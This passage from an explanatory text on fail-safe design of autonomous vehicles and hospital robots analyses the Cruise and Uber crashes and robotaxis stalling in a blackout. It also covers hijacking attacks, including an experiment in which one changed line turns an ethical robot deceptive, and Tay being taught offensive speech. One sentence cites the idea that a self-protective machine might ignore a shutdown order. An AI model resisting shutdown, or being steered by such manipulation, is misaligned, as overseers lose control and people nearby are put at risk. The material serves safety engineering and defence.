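Definitions agree only roughly. Some publications use "fail-operational" for a system that keeps just enough function to reach a safe state, which others would call degraded. So a buyer who sees the term in a brochure should ask what still works after a fault, and for how long.

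Stolte and colleagues found two conditions in the literature for calling something fail-safe that matter for the accidents below. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the term for a component only in relation to a stated kind of failure and situation. Some authors also require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until something outside it, such as a person pressing a reset button, releases it.

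The safe state also has to cover the whole machine, not just its computer. The hospital robot's computer could shut down correctly and leave the robot rolling down a ramp. Brakes that clamp whenever they lose power would prevent this.

### The minimal risk condition

In an ordinary car, the driver is the fallback. A driverless car needs a fallback state of its own, which J3016, a widely used guide to driving automation from the standards body SAE, calls the **minimal risk condition**. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. The movement that leads to it, such as pulling over, is a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three triggers: a fault, reaching the limits of the conditions the car can handle, and an unexpected event.

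The term "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe the fallback state is. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle cannot minimise risk without analysing its surroundings, and that simply stopping may leave the risk unacceptably high.

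### The argument for stopping

The case for stopping as the default rests on three premises:

1. A stopped machine harms nobody.
2. The machine can always reach a stop.
3. Not acting is morally neutral, so the machine wrongs nobody by standing still.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) traces the first premise to the idea that less motion means less risk. The idea has considerable merit, since a stationary robot cannot run anyone over and engineers can verify a command to brake far more easily than a command to find a better place to wait.

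The argument works best for a railway signal that turns red when its equipment fails. Engineers space signals so that a train has room to stop, and the signals behind a stopped train hold back the next one. Trains cannot swerve around each other, and passengers usually suffer only a delay. All three premises are close to true, but only because the rest of the railway is designed for trains to stop. The simulated train fire in the tunnel is an exception even on a railway.

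The second premise is false for an aircraft, which has to keep flying until it can land. Its flight controls must therefore be fail-operational, or at least work well enough after a fault for the aircraft to reach a runway.

The safe fallback state is less obvious for a ship, which can drift after its engines shut down. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, by Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, explains that a failure in automatic sailing or dynamic positioning can make a ship lose its position and, at worst, collide. Dynamic positioning uses thrusters to hold a ship in place against wind and current, so staying still requires working machinery. If a ship shuts down its engines 900 metres from some rocks and drifts towards them at half a metre per second, it has 30 minutes before it hits them.

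### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which also hit her. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Time after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi is moving at 18.6 mph; its software judges the collision to be a side impact |
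| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that it is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, makes the taxi begin to slow |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest |

The Cruise car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise gave the same distance and explanation, that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. If its wheel had not slipped, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

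Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that the law firm that produced the main report had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports are as favourable to Cruise as possible, which makes the damaging details more credible. For example, according to the technical report, an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

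The car began dragging the person when it left its stop to look for a better one. This suggests that the extra harm came from that move, not from the sudden stop, which Tandon and colleagues blame. Stopping with a person under the car was not harmless, so the first premise fails here, but staying put would have been much better than moving. When firefighters and police arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was.

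The reports found no hardware or software failure. The car's cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but its software did not recognise them. Pulling over could have been a sensible response to a scrape along the side of the car, but it was a terrible one with somebody underneath.

In August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped together and blocked narrow streets in North Beach. Koopman suggests that public criticism may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. He recommends that after a collision, a car should stay still until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, and should wait briefly for remote help. Cruise's car waited a twentieth of a second. The company's remote staff had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet in slightly delayed video, so waiting about ten seconds might have given them enough time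 to intervene.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

Two years later, cars in the same city did wait for remote help. A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

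Waymo (2026) told its state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed the usual number, and some cars stood at dark junctions until somebody answered. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and forced other drivers to swerve around them.

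Waymo's cars recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though the company cautions that some were in ordinary traffic rather than at dark signals. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at most 63 cars, which is consistent with the figure of more than 60 that city officials gave in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

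The effect on emergency services is less clear. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company's later filing mentions two cars that emergency crews had to move. City officials described many more, and The Voice of San Francisco quotes one who said that a staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that the city and the company agree that emergency crews do too much of the work of removing the cars.

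The whole fleet shared remote assistance as a barrier, so the cars' failures were not independent. A simple model with invented figures shows how more frequent requests can overwhelm it. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants and each request takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 40 a minute. If each car asks for help once per hour of driving, there are about 13 requests a minute and few cars wait. If each asks after every ten minutes of driving, there could be up to 80 a minute. The backlog then grows until 400 cars are waiting and the other 400 are making 40 requests a minute, matching the assistants' capacity. At that point, each car waits ten minutes for every ten it drives.

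Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. Both should help in the next power cut, but they may not help in an emergency that nobody has planned for, such as a flood that causes every car to send requests about the same kind of street.

The cars also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that clearing the jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

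Cruise's car should have waited for a person instead of pulling over at once. Some of Waymo's cars waited for confirmation at junctions they should have cleared. Neither response is safe in every situation, so a better rule would depend on what has happened. After a possible collision with a person, the car would stay still until somebody released it. At a junction where the traffic lights are out and the car has touched nobody, it would wait for a limited time, perhaps 30 seconds, then clear the junction and park.

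### Is standing still neutral?

Defenders of the third premise can appeal to the common moral view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If a car cannot reliably identify what is in front of it, driving on and killing someone seems worse than stopping and making someone late. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for moving than for stopping.

A stop can be an act rather than an omission. A car that stops in front of a fire station blocks it, whatever the reason for the stop. In 2026 a driverless car reportedly stalled in a road in Austin and obstructed an ambulance on its way to a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. Tandon and colleagues do not show that the delay changed anyone's outcome, but delaying an ambulance is clearly dangerous.

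The hospital robot's case is different because the hospital gave it a job that a porter would otherwise have done. The patient in the theatre now depends on the robot to deliver the blood, so stopping in the corridor breaks a commitment the hospital made. It also matters that the designers chose the stop in advance, in calm conditions.

### Ranking the fallback states

Designers can provide several fallbacks and rank them for each situation. *Automated vehicles* considers the hard shoulder the least risky place to stop on a motorway. Stopping in a traffic lane there is usually unsafe because the other vehicles are moving so much faster. A car that has stopped in a lane should therefore try to rejoin the traffic or limp to the shoulder, with a remote operator checking whether it can. Limping is also dangerous, since a faulty car might swerve into a faster lane. On a slower road, stopping in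 the lane is less risky.

A similar ranking for the hospital robot might look like this.

| Situation | First choice | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The camera fails and the corridor is clear | Continue at 0.3 metres per second, using the laser scanner | Stop against the wall and call a porter |
| Someone is on the floor and the robot has not touched them | Stop, call staff and ask for a porter to fetch the blood | Sound an alarm and unlock the blood for any member of staff |
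| The robot may have touched someone | Stay still and call for help | Stay still and sound an alarm |
| The fire alarm sounds | Move out of the escape route into a side room | Stop against the wall |

Every extra row gives the robot another chance to misclassify its situation. Cruise's car in effect picked the wrong row when it classed a frontal collision as a side impact. The designers should arrange the rows so that a mistake does as little harm as possible. Here, any sign of contact puts the robot in the third row, even if it may only have bumped a trolley, because a needless call to staff takes a few minutes of their time, whereas dragging a patient could kill them.

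A longer list is also harder to verify and gives an attacker more to exploit, since anyone who learns what triggers a fallback could set it off on purpose.

### Choosing with an online risk model

A fixed ranking cannot take account of everything that changes during a voyage. Utne and colleagues outline a control system for autonomous ships that estimates risk while the ship is sailing, in two phases:

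1. **Hazard analysis.** The analysts use STPA to identify hazardous events and trace their causes.
2. **Risk model.** They turn the results into a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors joined by arrows, in which each arrow means that one factor influences another. A table for each factor gives the probability of its possible states, given the states of the factors that influence it.

As sensor readings arrive, the network updates the probability of each hazardous event, so the ship can act on an early warning. This works only if the ship's sensors can detect the causes of these events during the voyage and the analysts know which combinations of causes are dangerous.

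An invented example shows how one reading can reverse a choice. A ship is about to enter a narrow channel, and there is a 1% chance that its engine will fail on the way through. A temperature alarm sounds before 90% of engine failures, but also on 5% of trips without one. If the alarm sounds, the chance of failure rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\% .$$

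Suppose an engine failure in the channel leads to a grounding half the time, while anchoring outside carries a 1% chance of drifting aground.

| | Risk of grounding if the ship continues | Risk if it anchors |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | About 0.05% | 1% |
| Alarm | About 7.7% | 1% |

Anchoring whenever there was doubt would put a ship at needless risk on most trips, but it would be much riskier to continue every time the alarm sounded.

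Utne and colleagues present a framework and a case study but no results from ships at sea. They want the model to prevent hazardous events so that the ship seldom needs a fallback. Using it to choose among fallback states, as in the example, is a natural extension. The model's probabilities are its weak point because there is little operating experience with autonomous ships to base them on. The model also covers only major accidents, so a hospital that adopted it would have to add harms such as leaving a patient exposed in a corridor.

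A model that chooses the fallback state is much harder to verify than a rule to brake. Designers can limit the danger by restricting the model to a short list of pre-verified fallback states and setting a fixed default in case the model fails.

### IEEE 7009

IEEE 7009-2024, the fail-safe design standard mentioned at the start, sets a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. It is meant for users and regulators as well as developers. IEEE approved it on 20 May 2024, published it on 5 July and lists it as active.

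According to a catalogue entry for IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the standard includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system can fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a system that does badly. IEEE's abstract for the finished standard does not mention the scale, so a buyer should check the standard itself before relying on a rating.

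A single rating would also be hard to interpret. Cruise's car might have scored well for pulling over after a burst tyre. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, an account of the drafting, lists three sources of failure: worn components, environmental stress, and the system's inadequate models of its environment. The third describes the Cruise accident well, and a test that only disconnects parts would not reveal such a flaw.

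### The person as a barrier

A person can act as a barrier in several roles. A **supervisor on board** watches the machine and can take the controls at any time. A **remote operator** helps when the machine requests it, usually while overseeing several machines at once. With **prior approval**, a person authorises an action or type of action before the machine carries it out.

For any of these to work, the person must have enough time. A remote operator can help only if

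$$t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \le t_{\text{available}} ,$$

where the terms on the left are the time until an operator is free, the time to understand the scene, the time to choose, and the time for the command to take effect.

Suppose an operator in the hospital's control room needs 15 seconds to understand the camera images, 10 to decide and 5 to send a command, for a total of 30 seconds. The robot's braking figures are unchanged. As in the earlier conflict between the hospital's rules, the robot finds someone two minutes into a five-minute delivery, and the theatre is a minute's drive away.

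| Decision | Time available | Time needed | Can the operator help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a person 1.8 metres ahead | 0.25 seconds | 30 seconds | No |
| Choose between staying and delivering the blood | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | Yes |
| The same choice, when ten robots ask one operator at once | 2 minutes | 30 seconds to 5 minutes | Only for the first four robots |

The operator cannot prevent the collision, but is quite a good safeguard against abandoning the person on the floor or the patient in the operating theatre. Stopping gives the operator time to think about what to do for the person on the floor, but it gives the patient no extra time.

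Degraded operation can help with the first decision. If the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second when it detects an unclear shape ten metres ahead, it takes about 33 seconds to reach the point where it must brake. Slowing down gives the operator just enough time to answer and delays the blood by less than half a minute.

Prior approval has no such time limit. A committee of surgeons, nurses and patients could spend a month deciding when the robot may leave someone on the floor. But they can approve actions only for situations they foresee, and their approval may become outdated when the hospital moves a ward.

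A remote operator also sees the corridor through the robot's own camera, so a blanket that hides the person from the camera may hide them from the operator too. Even with a clear view, people make mistakes, as when Waymo's remote assistant answered "No" to the question about the school bus.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Having enough time to take over doesn't help if the person isn't paying attention. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account.

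The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

At least four barriers might still have protected her.

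| Barrier | What had happened to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking | It was off whenever Uber's system was driving | The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands |
| Hard braking by Uber's own system | Uber had programmed a one-second delay, and no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Uber feared false alarms and expected the operator to intervene |
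| A second operator in the car | Uber had dropped this role about five months earlier | A tablet had made it easier for one person to make notes |
| The remaining operator | She was looking down, and her phone was streaming a video | NTSB calls this a typical effect of complacency about automation |

The system gave the operator no warning when the one-second delay began. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

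Braking would probably have made a large difference even at that late stage. If the car had braked at once at the highest rate Uber's system allowed, 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached the pedestrian at about 18 miles per hour, about 0.4 seconds later than it did. This ignores the time brakes take to reach full force, so the real speed would have been higher. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed only another 2.1 feet to get clear, about half a second at a normal walking pace.

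Volvo simulated its own braking system in 20 variations of the crash. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, a British research centre repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and an ordinary Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

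Uber had a technical reason for switching off the Volvo system, and the NTSB does not dismiss it. But Uber's own system did not fully replace the functions it had removed, and the company relied on the operator to make up the difference. The operator seems to have relied on the car, which would not have seemed risky because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, so she would have missed the start of an emergency at a random moment about one time in three. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Improving the software can therefore make the operator less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

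After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo system could stay on. It also put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera that raises an alert when the operator in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Uber could evidently have made these changes before it relied so heavily on one person.

### Authority and blame

There are reasons to keep a person in charge even if people are no more reliable than machines. A person can notice something the software has no category for. In the Cruise accident, the remote staff could see that the car had hit a pedestrian while its software was still treating the event as a side impact. A person can also explain a decision to the people it affected and accept that it was wrong.

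Some people believe that a machine, however accurate, should never make certain decisions, above all the decision to kill. Governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The main objection to human takeover is that the person may take the blame without having real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Here, the person protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

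The Uber case supports the objection only in part. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez therefore had some control and gave it up by not watching the road.

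Blaming Vasquez, the operator, for the video does not reduce Uber's responsibility. Uber asked one person to do a job that research shows people do badly, and its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings that would have revealed the problem. Macrae adds that operators and other staff had no power to halt testing if they saw a safety concern. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture.

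A hospital that counts its control-room operator as a barrier should give that person enough time, a clear view, a command that works, and permission to stop the robots without having to justify a false alarm. It should also test the arrangement, for instance by staging an unannounced emergency each week. If the operator misses three of 20, the hospital should use a failure rate of about 15% in its risk estimate and examine the workload as a possible cause before examining the operator's performance.

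## Attacks that take over the machine's decisions

Besides faults, mistakes and bad luck, the hospital robot's barriers may also have to deal with **hijacking**, in which an attacker influences what the machine decides. The attacker doesn't need to control the whole machine. For example, someone who gets the robot to classify a patient as laundry has changed its decision without sending any command to the wheels.

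### Why the probabilities no longer multiply

Random faults rarely disable every barrier at once, but an attacker looks for an input that defeats them all. In the earlier example, two programs failed together on only 1 input in 10,000 because 1% of inputs were hard. An attacker who supplies only hard inputs raises the rate of joint failure to 1 in 100. An input that defeats both programs will probably work every time until someone fixes the programs.

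Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the chances that barriers A and B fail in situation $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability of that situation in normal use. The chance that both fail is

$$\text{by accident: } \sum_x p(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) \qquad\qquad \text{under attack: up to } \max_x\, \theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) ,$$

where the maximum covers the situations the attacker can bring about. Tests in ordinary corridors help to estimate the first number but give little information about the second.

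Extra copies help against some attacks but not others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the 13 root servers of the internet's address system, any one of which was meant to be enough. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes 13 times the effort of breaking into one. If the servers all share a flaw, an attacker who has used it to break into one can break into the other 12 with almost no extra effort. And if corrupting one server can mislead the rest, having more servers only gives the attacker more places to start.

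Littlewood and Strigini still defend the use of probability because attackers are uncertain about the system and its owners are uncertain about the attackers. That uncertainty is a good reason to compare designs using probabilities, but there is hardly any data for estimating the chance of a single attack by a hostile government.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two barriers also understates the risk if the barriers are linked. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over the robot's planner and a 1% chance of taking over its checker directly. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both. But if an attacker who controls the planner has a 50% chance of taking over the checker through their connection, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 200.

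*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) calculates how reliable a chemical reactor's safety system must be when attackers can target both it and the separate control system. If attacks are ignored, the safety system can fail at most 1 in 113 times it is needed and still meet the safety target. The limit tightens to 1 in 500 if a direct attack on the safety system has a 0.3% chance of succeeding and an attacker who has compromised the control system has about a 4% chance of compromising the safety system through it. If the chance of a successful direct attack exceeds about 0.7%, no safety system can meet the target, however reliable its parts are. The attack probabilities are based partly on judgment, so these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

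### What an attacker can influence

The table lists the main ways to influence the hospital robot's decisions, with a barrier for each.

| Target | Possible effect | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The robot does not recognise a person on the floor | Different kinds of sensor that check each other |
| Instructions | A false order sends it away from someone who needs help | Limits on who can give orders and on what any order can do |
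| Stored rules | It no longer calls staff | A check that nobody has altered the rules, and a protected backup copy |
| Software updates | The planner and the checker both change for the worse | Signed updates, tested first and installed on one component at a time |
| Remote link | The control room sees false images or cannot reach the robot | An encrypted link that verifies both ends, and a safe way to work without it |

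People may not need technical skill to influence a machine through its instructions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation. Users quickly taught it to make offensive statements, and Microsoft withdrew it 16 hours after launch. The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which children discover that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it. Annoyed passengers might then get the safeguard switched off, though the children never intended this. A machine that learns from the public therefore needs some limits that learning cannot change.

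### The shell game

In a shell game, a player guesses which cup hides a ball, and a swindler tries to make sure the guess is wrong. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) staged a version with two NAO humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for the human player and the other was its assistant. Two marked places on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. Only the assistant knew which was right when the "human" set off towards one of them.

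The assistant had an ethical layer, which predicts the consequences of possible actions and judges them. About once a second, it considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left button, walking to the right button, pointing left and pointing right. For each, it predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that the "human" would go wherever it pointed. It then gave each robot's predicted position a score,

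$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}} ,$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away. The layer imposed the action with the highest overall value if the gap between the best and worst values exceeded 0.2.

Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the one line of code that combined the score for the "human", $q_h$, and the assistant's own score, $q_r$, into the overall value.

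| Version | Overall value | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Points to the right button if the "human" heads for the wrong one; otherwise does nothing |
| Competitive | $q_r$ | Goes to the right button itself, blocking the "human" if necessary |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Points to the wrong button if the "human" heads for the right one; otherwise does nothing |

Suppose the "human" is heading for the right button. Doing nothing scores about 1 and pointing to the wrong button scores 0.08, so the ethical version does nothing. Adding a minus sign to both scores is enough to make the aggressive version point to the wrong button, because −0.08 is higher than −1.

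The researchers had full access to the code, so their experiment shows how little an attacker would need to change after getting in, but not how hard it is to get in. The "human" also obeyed every gesture, and no second component checked the assistant's advice.

### Should designers leave ethical rules out?

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that there are serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

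1. A robot that makes explicit ethical decisions must be able to predict what will help or harm people.
2. A small change to its rules can turn that ability against people.
3. No technical measure can guarantee that attackers will never make such a change.
4. A robot without explicit ethics is much harder to turn into a weapon, because its behaviour does not depend on a few rules.
5. The danger is great enough to cast doubt on the benefits of explicit ethics.

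They also describe two risks that involve no break-in. A manufacturer might build in subtly unethical behaviour for profit, or a user or support engineer might choose bad settings. They recommend hard-coding the settings, but this does not help if the manufacturer is dishonest.

The first version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) still advocated ethical robots, and Winfield wrote in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) that their benefits far outweighed the risks. Winfield explained the change of mind in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). The experiment was the same, so the change was in Winfield's view of whether anyone could keep attackers out.

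In 2022, security researchers at Cynerio reported flaws in the server that controls Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and other supplies around hospitals. According to *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an attacker could have taken control of the robots without a password. The severity score was 9.8 out of 10. HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022) warned the health sector about the flaws on 13 April. Aethon updated the software and checked the firewalls at every site, and CISA knew of no public exploits of the flaws. An attacker would have used the robots' ordinary controls, so the attack would have worked whether or not the robots had ethical rules.

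In *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, Atkinson (2015) argues that any machine that sets goals and divides its attention between them gives attackers ways to subvert it. An attacker might distract it from its proper task or create a conflict between its goals. A machine with a goal of protecting itself might ignore an order to shut down. Atkinson reasons from how such systems work and reports no tests, so these are possibilities to investigate. Vanderelst and Winfield could answer that a hijacked cart is less dangerous than a hijacked robot that understands people.

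A system without explicit rules still makes ethical decisions. A car, for example, needs a threshold for how likely a shape is to be a person before it brakes. Raising this threshold from 1% to 99% would be as small a change as the minus sign in the shell game, and it might be harder to spot in software with no separate set of rules. Putting the rules in one small file gives attackers a clear target, but makes the rules easier to protect and inspect.

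The damage a hijacked component can do depends on its authority. The layer in the shell game could make the robot carry out any of five actions, whereas a checker that can only slow or stop the robot can do less harm. An attacker who takes over the checker might let bad proposals through or stop the robot needlessly, but could not use it to introduce a new harmful action. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Poulsen similarly wants robots to make ethical decisions only in limited situations fixed in advance. Winfield, a co-author, remained sceptical of using such robots in the real world but valued them for research.

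The argument is therefore a better reason to limit an ethical layer's authority than to leave ethical rules out. Without those rules, the hospital robot would drive past people who have collapsed, whether or not it was under attack.

### Should a failed check switch the ethics off?

As a defence, Vanderelst and Winfield consider having the robot verify its ethical rules with a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would switch off its ethics and keep operating. They doubt that this would stop determined attackers, who might steal the keys. Winfield's 2016 article describes a similar scheme, in which the server issues a "cryptographic ethics ticket" that enables the ethical functions.

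The argument for switching off a robot's ethics after a failed check is that corrupted ethics are worse than none. In the shell game, the ideal ethical assistant leads the "human" to the right button every time, the aggressive one never does, and a "human" with no help is right half the time. Suppose a fraction $h$ of failed checks are real attacks that have made the robot aggressive, and the rest are false alarms. After a failed check, the "human" succeeds with probability $1-h$ if the ethics stay on and 0.5 if they are switched off. Switching them off helps only if more than half of the failed checks are real attacks.

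Most failed checks would probably come from ordinary network trouble, not attacks. Suppose the hospital robot checks its rules before each of 50 runs a day and cannot reach the server 1 time in 200. It would lose its ethical rules about once every four days. An attacker could also remove the rules by blocking the connection, without having to forge them.

The break-even point would be lower if a hijacked robot could do something much worse than give bad advice. Even so, designers can avoid running the robot with suspect rules or none by keeping an approved copy of its rules in memory that the network cannot change. The robot returns to that copy when a check fails. It is then still required to call staff, and an attacker gains much less from blocking the server.

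### Defences that do not rely on the planner

A **digital signature** lets the robot check its rules without contacting a server. The hospital uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the rules file, and the robot checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has altered even one character of the file, the check fails. The robot can check software updates the same way. It should also refuse old versions, because an outdated file with a known weakness still has a valid signature.

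A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file works properly. The Waymo release that made cars drive past school buses came from the company itself, so a signature check would have accepted it.

**Separate hardware** for the checker makes it harder for an attacker to move from one component to another. Tantawy and colleagues explain that IEC 61511, a safety standard for industrial processes, strongly recommends completely separating the control and safety systems, including their sensors, computers, valves and power supplies, but many plants leave a data link between them. The hospital robot also needs a link, because the checker must receive the planner's proposals. The designers can restrict this link to short messages about speed and direction, and give the planner no way to change the checker's software.

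*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid factory robot whose main protection is an external light curtain that triggers a stop when somebody crosses it. The robot also has an onboard laser-based stop, but the paper leaves this out of the safety claim because its independence is not established. Even the external stop relies on some of the robot's own control system, because the robot must keep its balance after stopping.

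**Physical limits** still work even if an attacker controls all the software. In the reactor study, a dike around the tank would contain a spill whatever the computers did. For the hospital robot, the equivalent is a motor and gears that cannot drive it above a certain speed on a level floor, so an attacker would have to alter the hardware to raise the limit.

Suppose the loaded robot weighs 100 kilograms and the route to the theatre is 270 metres.

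| Maximum speed | Energy at that speed | Time to the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 113 joules | 3 minutes |
| 1.2 m/s | 72 joules | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| 0.75 m/s | 28 joules | 6 minutes |

The slowest setting is the safest for people in the corridor but misses the five-minute deadline for urgent blood. The middle setting meets the deadline and cuts the energy of a collision by more than a third. The designers could also limit the motor's force so the robot cannot push hard against someone it has trapped.

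IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022) says an attack on the TUG robots could have caused "chaos of the low-speed variety". Low speed rules out some injuries, but a slow robot can still block a doorway, withhold medicine or show strangers its camera images. It can also mislead people, as the aggressive robot in the shell game did by pointing.

**Cross-checked sensors** force an attacker to deceive two devices consistently. Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack, suggests choosing sensors with different weaknesses. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10% of one type of attack and 30% of another, while C misses 40% of the first and 10% of the second. If the two types are equally common, C is the worst detector on average. But if detectors fail independently within each type, A and B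 together miss 5% of attacks, while A and C miss 3.5%. An attacker who knows the system will use the type it is worse at detecting, which gets past A and B 9% of the time and past A and C 4% of the time.

Detecting an attack protects people only if someone or something can intervene in time, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. If a robot's software takes two seconds to detect an attack, the robot can travel three metres at full speed before anything responds.

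### Analysing safety and security together

Safety engineers traditionally focus on accidents and security engineers on attacks, although both can hurt the same people. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and found that researchers still mostly treat safety and security separately.

**STPA-Sec** extends STPA, the hazard analysis based on control, to security. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) traces it to Young and Leveson. The team still looks for unsafe commands and their causes, but also asks whether someone could create those causes deliberately. For example, an attacker could send the hospital robot a false acknowledgement, making it leave a patient too soon, just as the control room's automatic acknowledgements do. The earlier requirement that a member of staff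 confirm that help is coming addresses both problems, provided the robot can verify who is confirming. *UniSTPA* (2025) mentions later versions of the method for connected cars, including one that estimates the risks numerically.

The main cybersecurity standard for road vehicles is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. It replaced an earlier guide, SAE J3061, according to *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025). ISO/SAE 21434 is based on a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers identify what an attacker might target, the damage that could follow and the possible attack paths. They then rate the impact and feasibility of each attack. The impact can include loss of privacy, which ISO 26262 does not cover.

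The standard allows engineers some choice in how they find threats. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) combines the standard with STRIDE, a list of six types of threat, and CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. These lists have the same uses and limits as the guide words in a hazard workshop.

UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life before a new type of vehicle can be approved in the countries that apply the regulation. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. Both are amended from time to time, so a manufacturer needs to check the version in force in each market. Neither the regulations nor ISO/SAE 21434 covers hospital robots, but a hospital could borrow their methods.

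### When safety and security conflict

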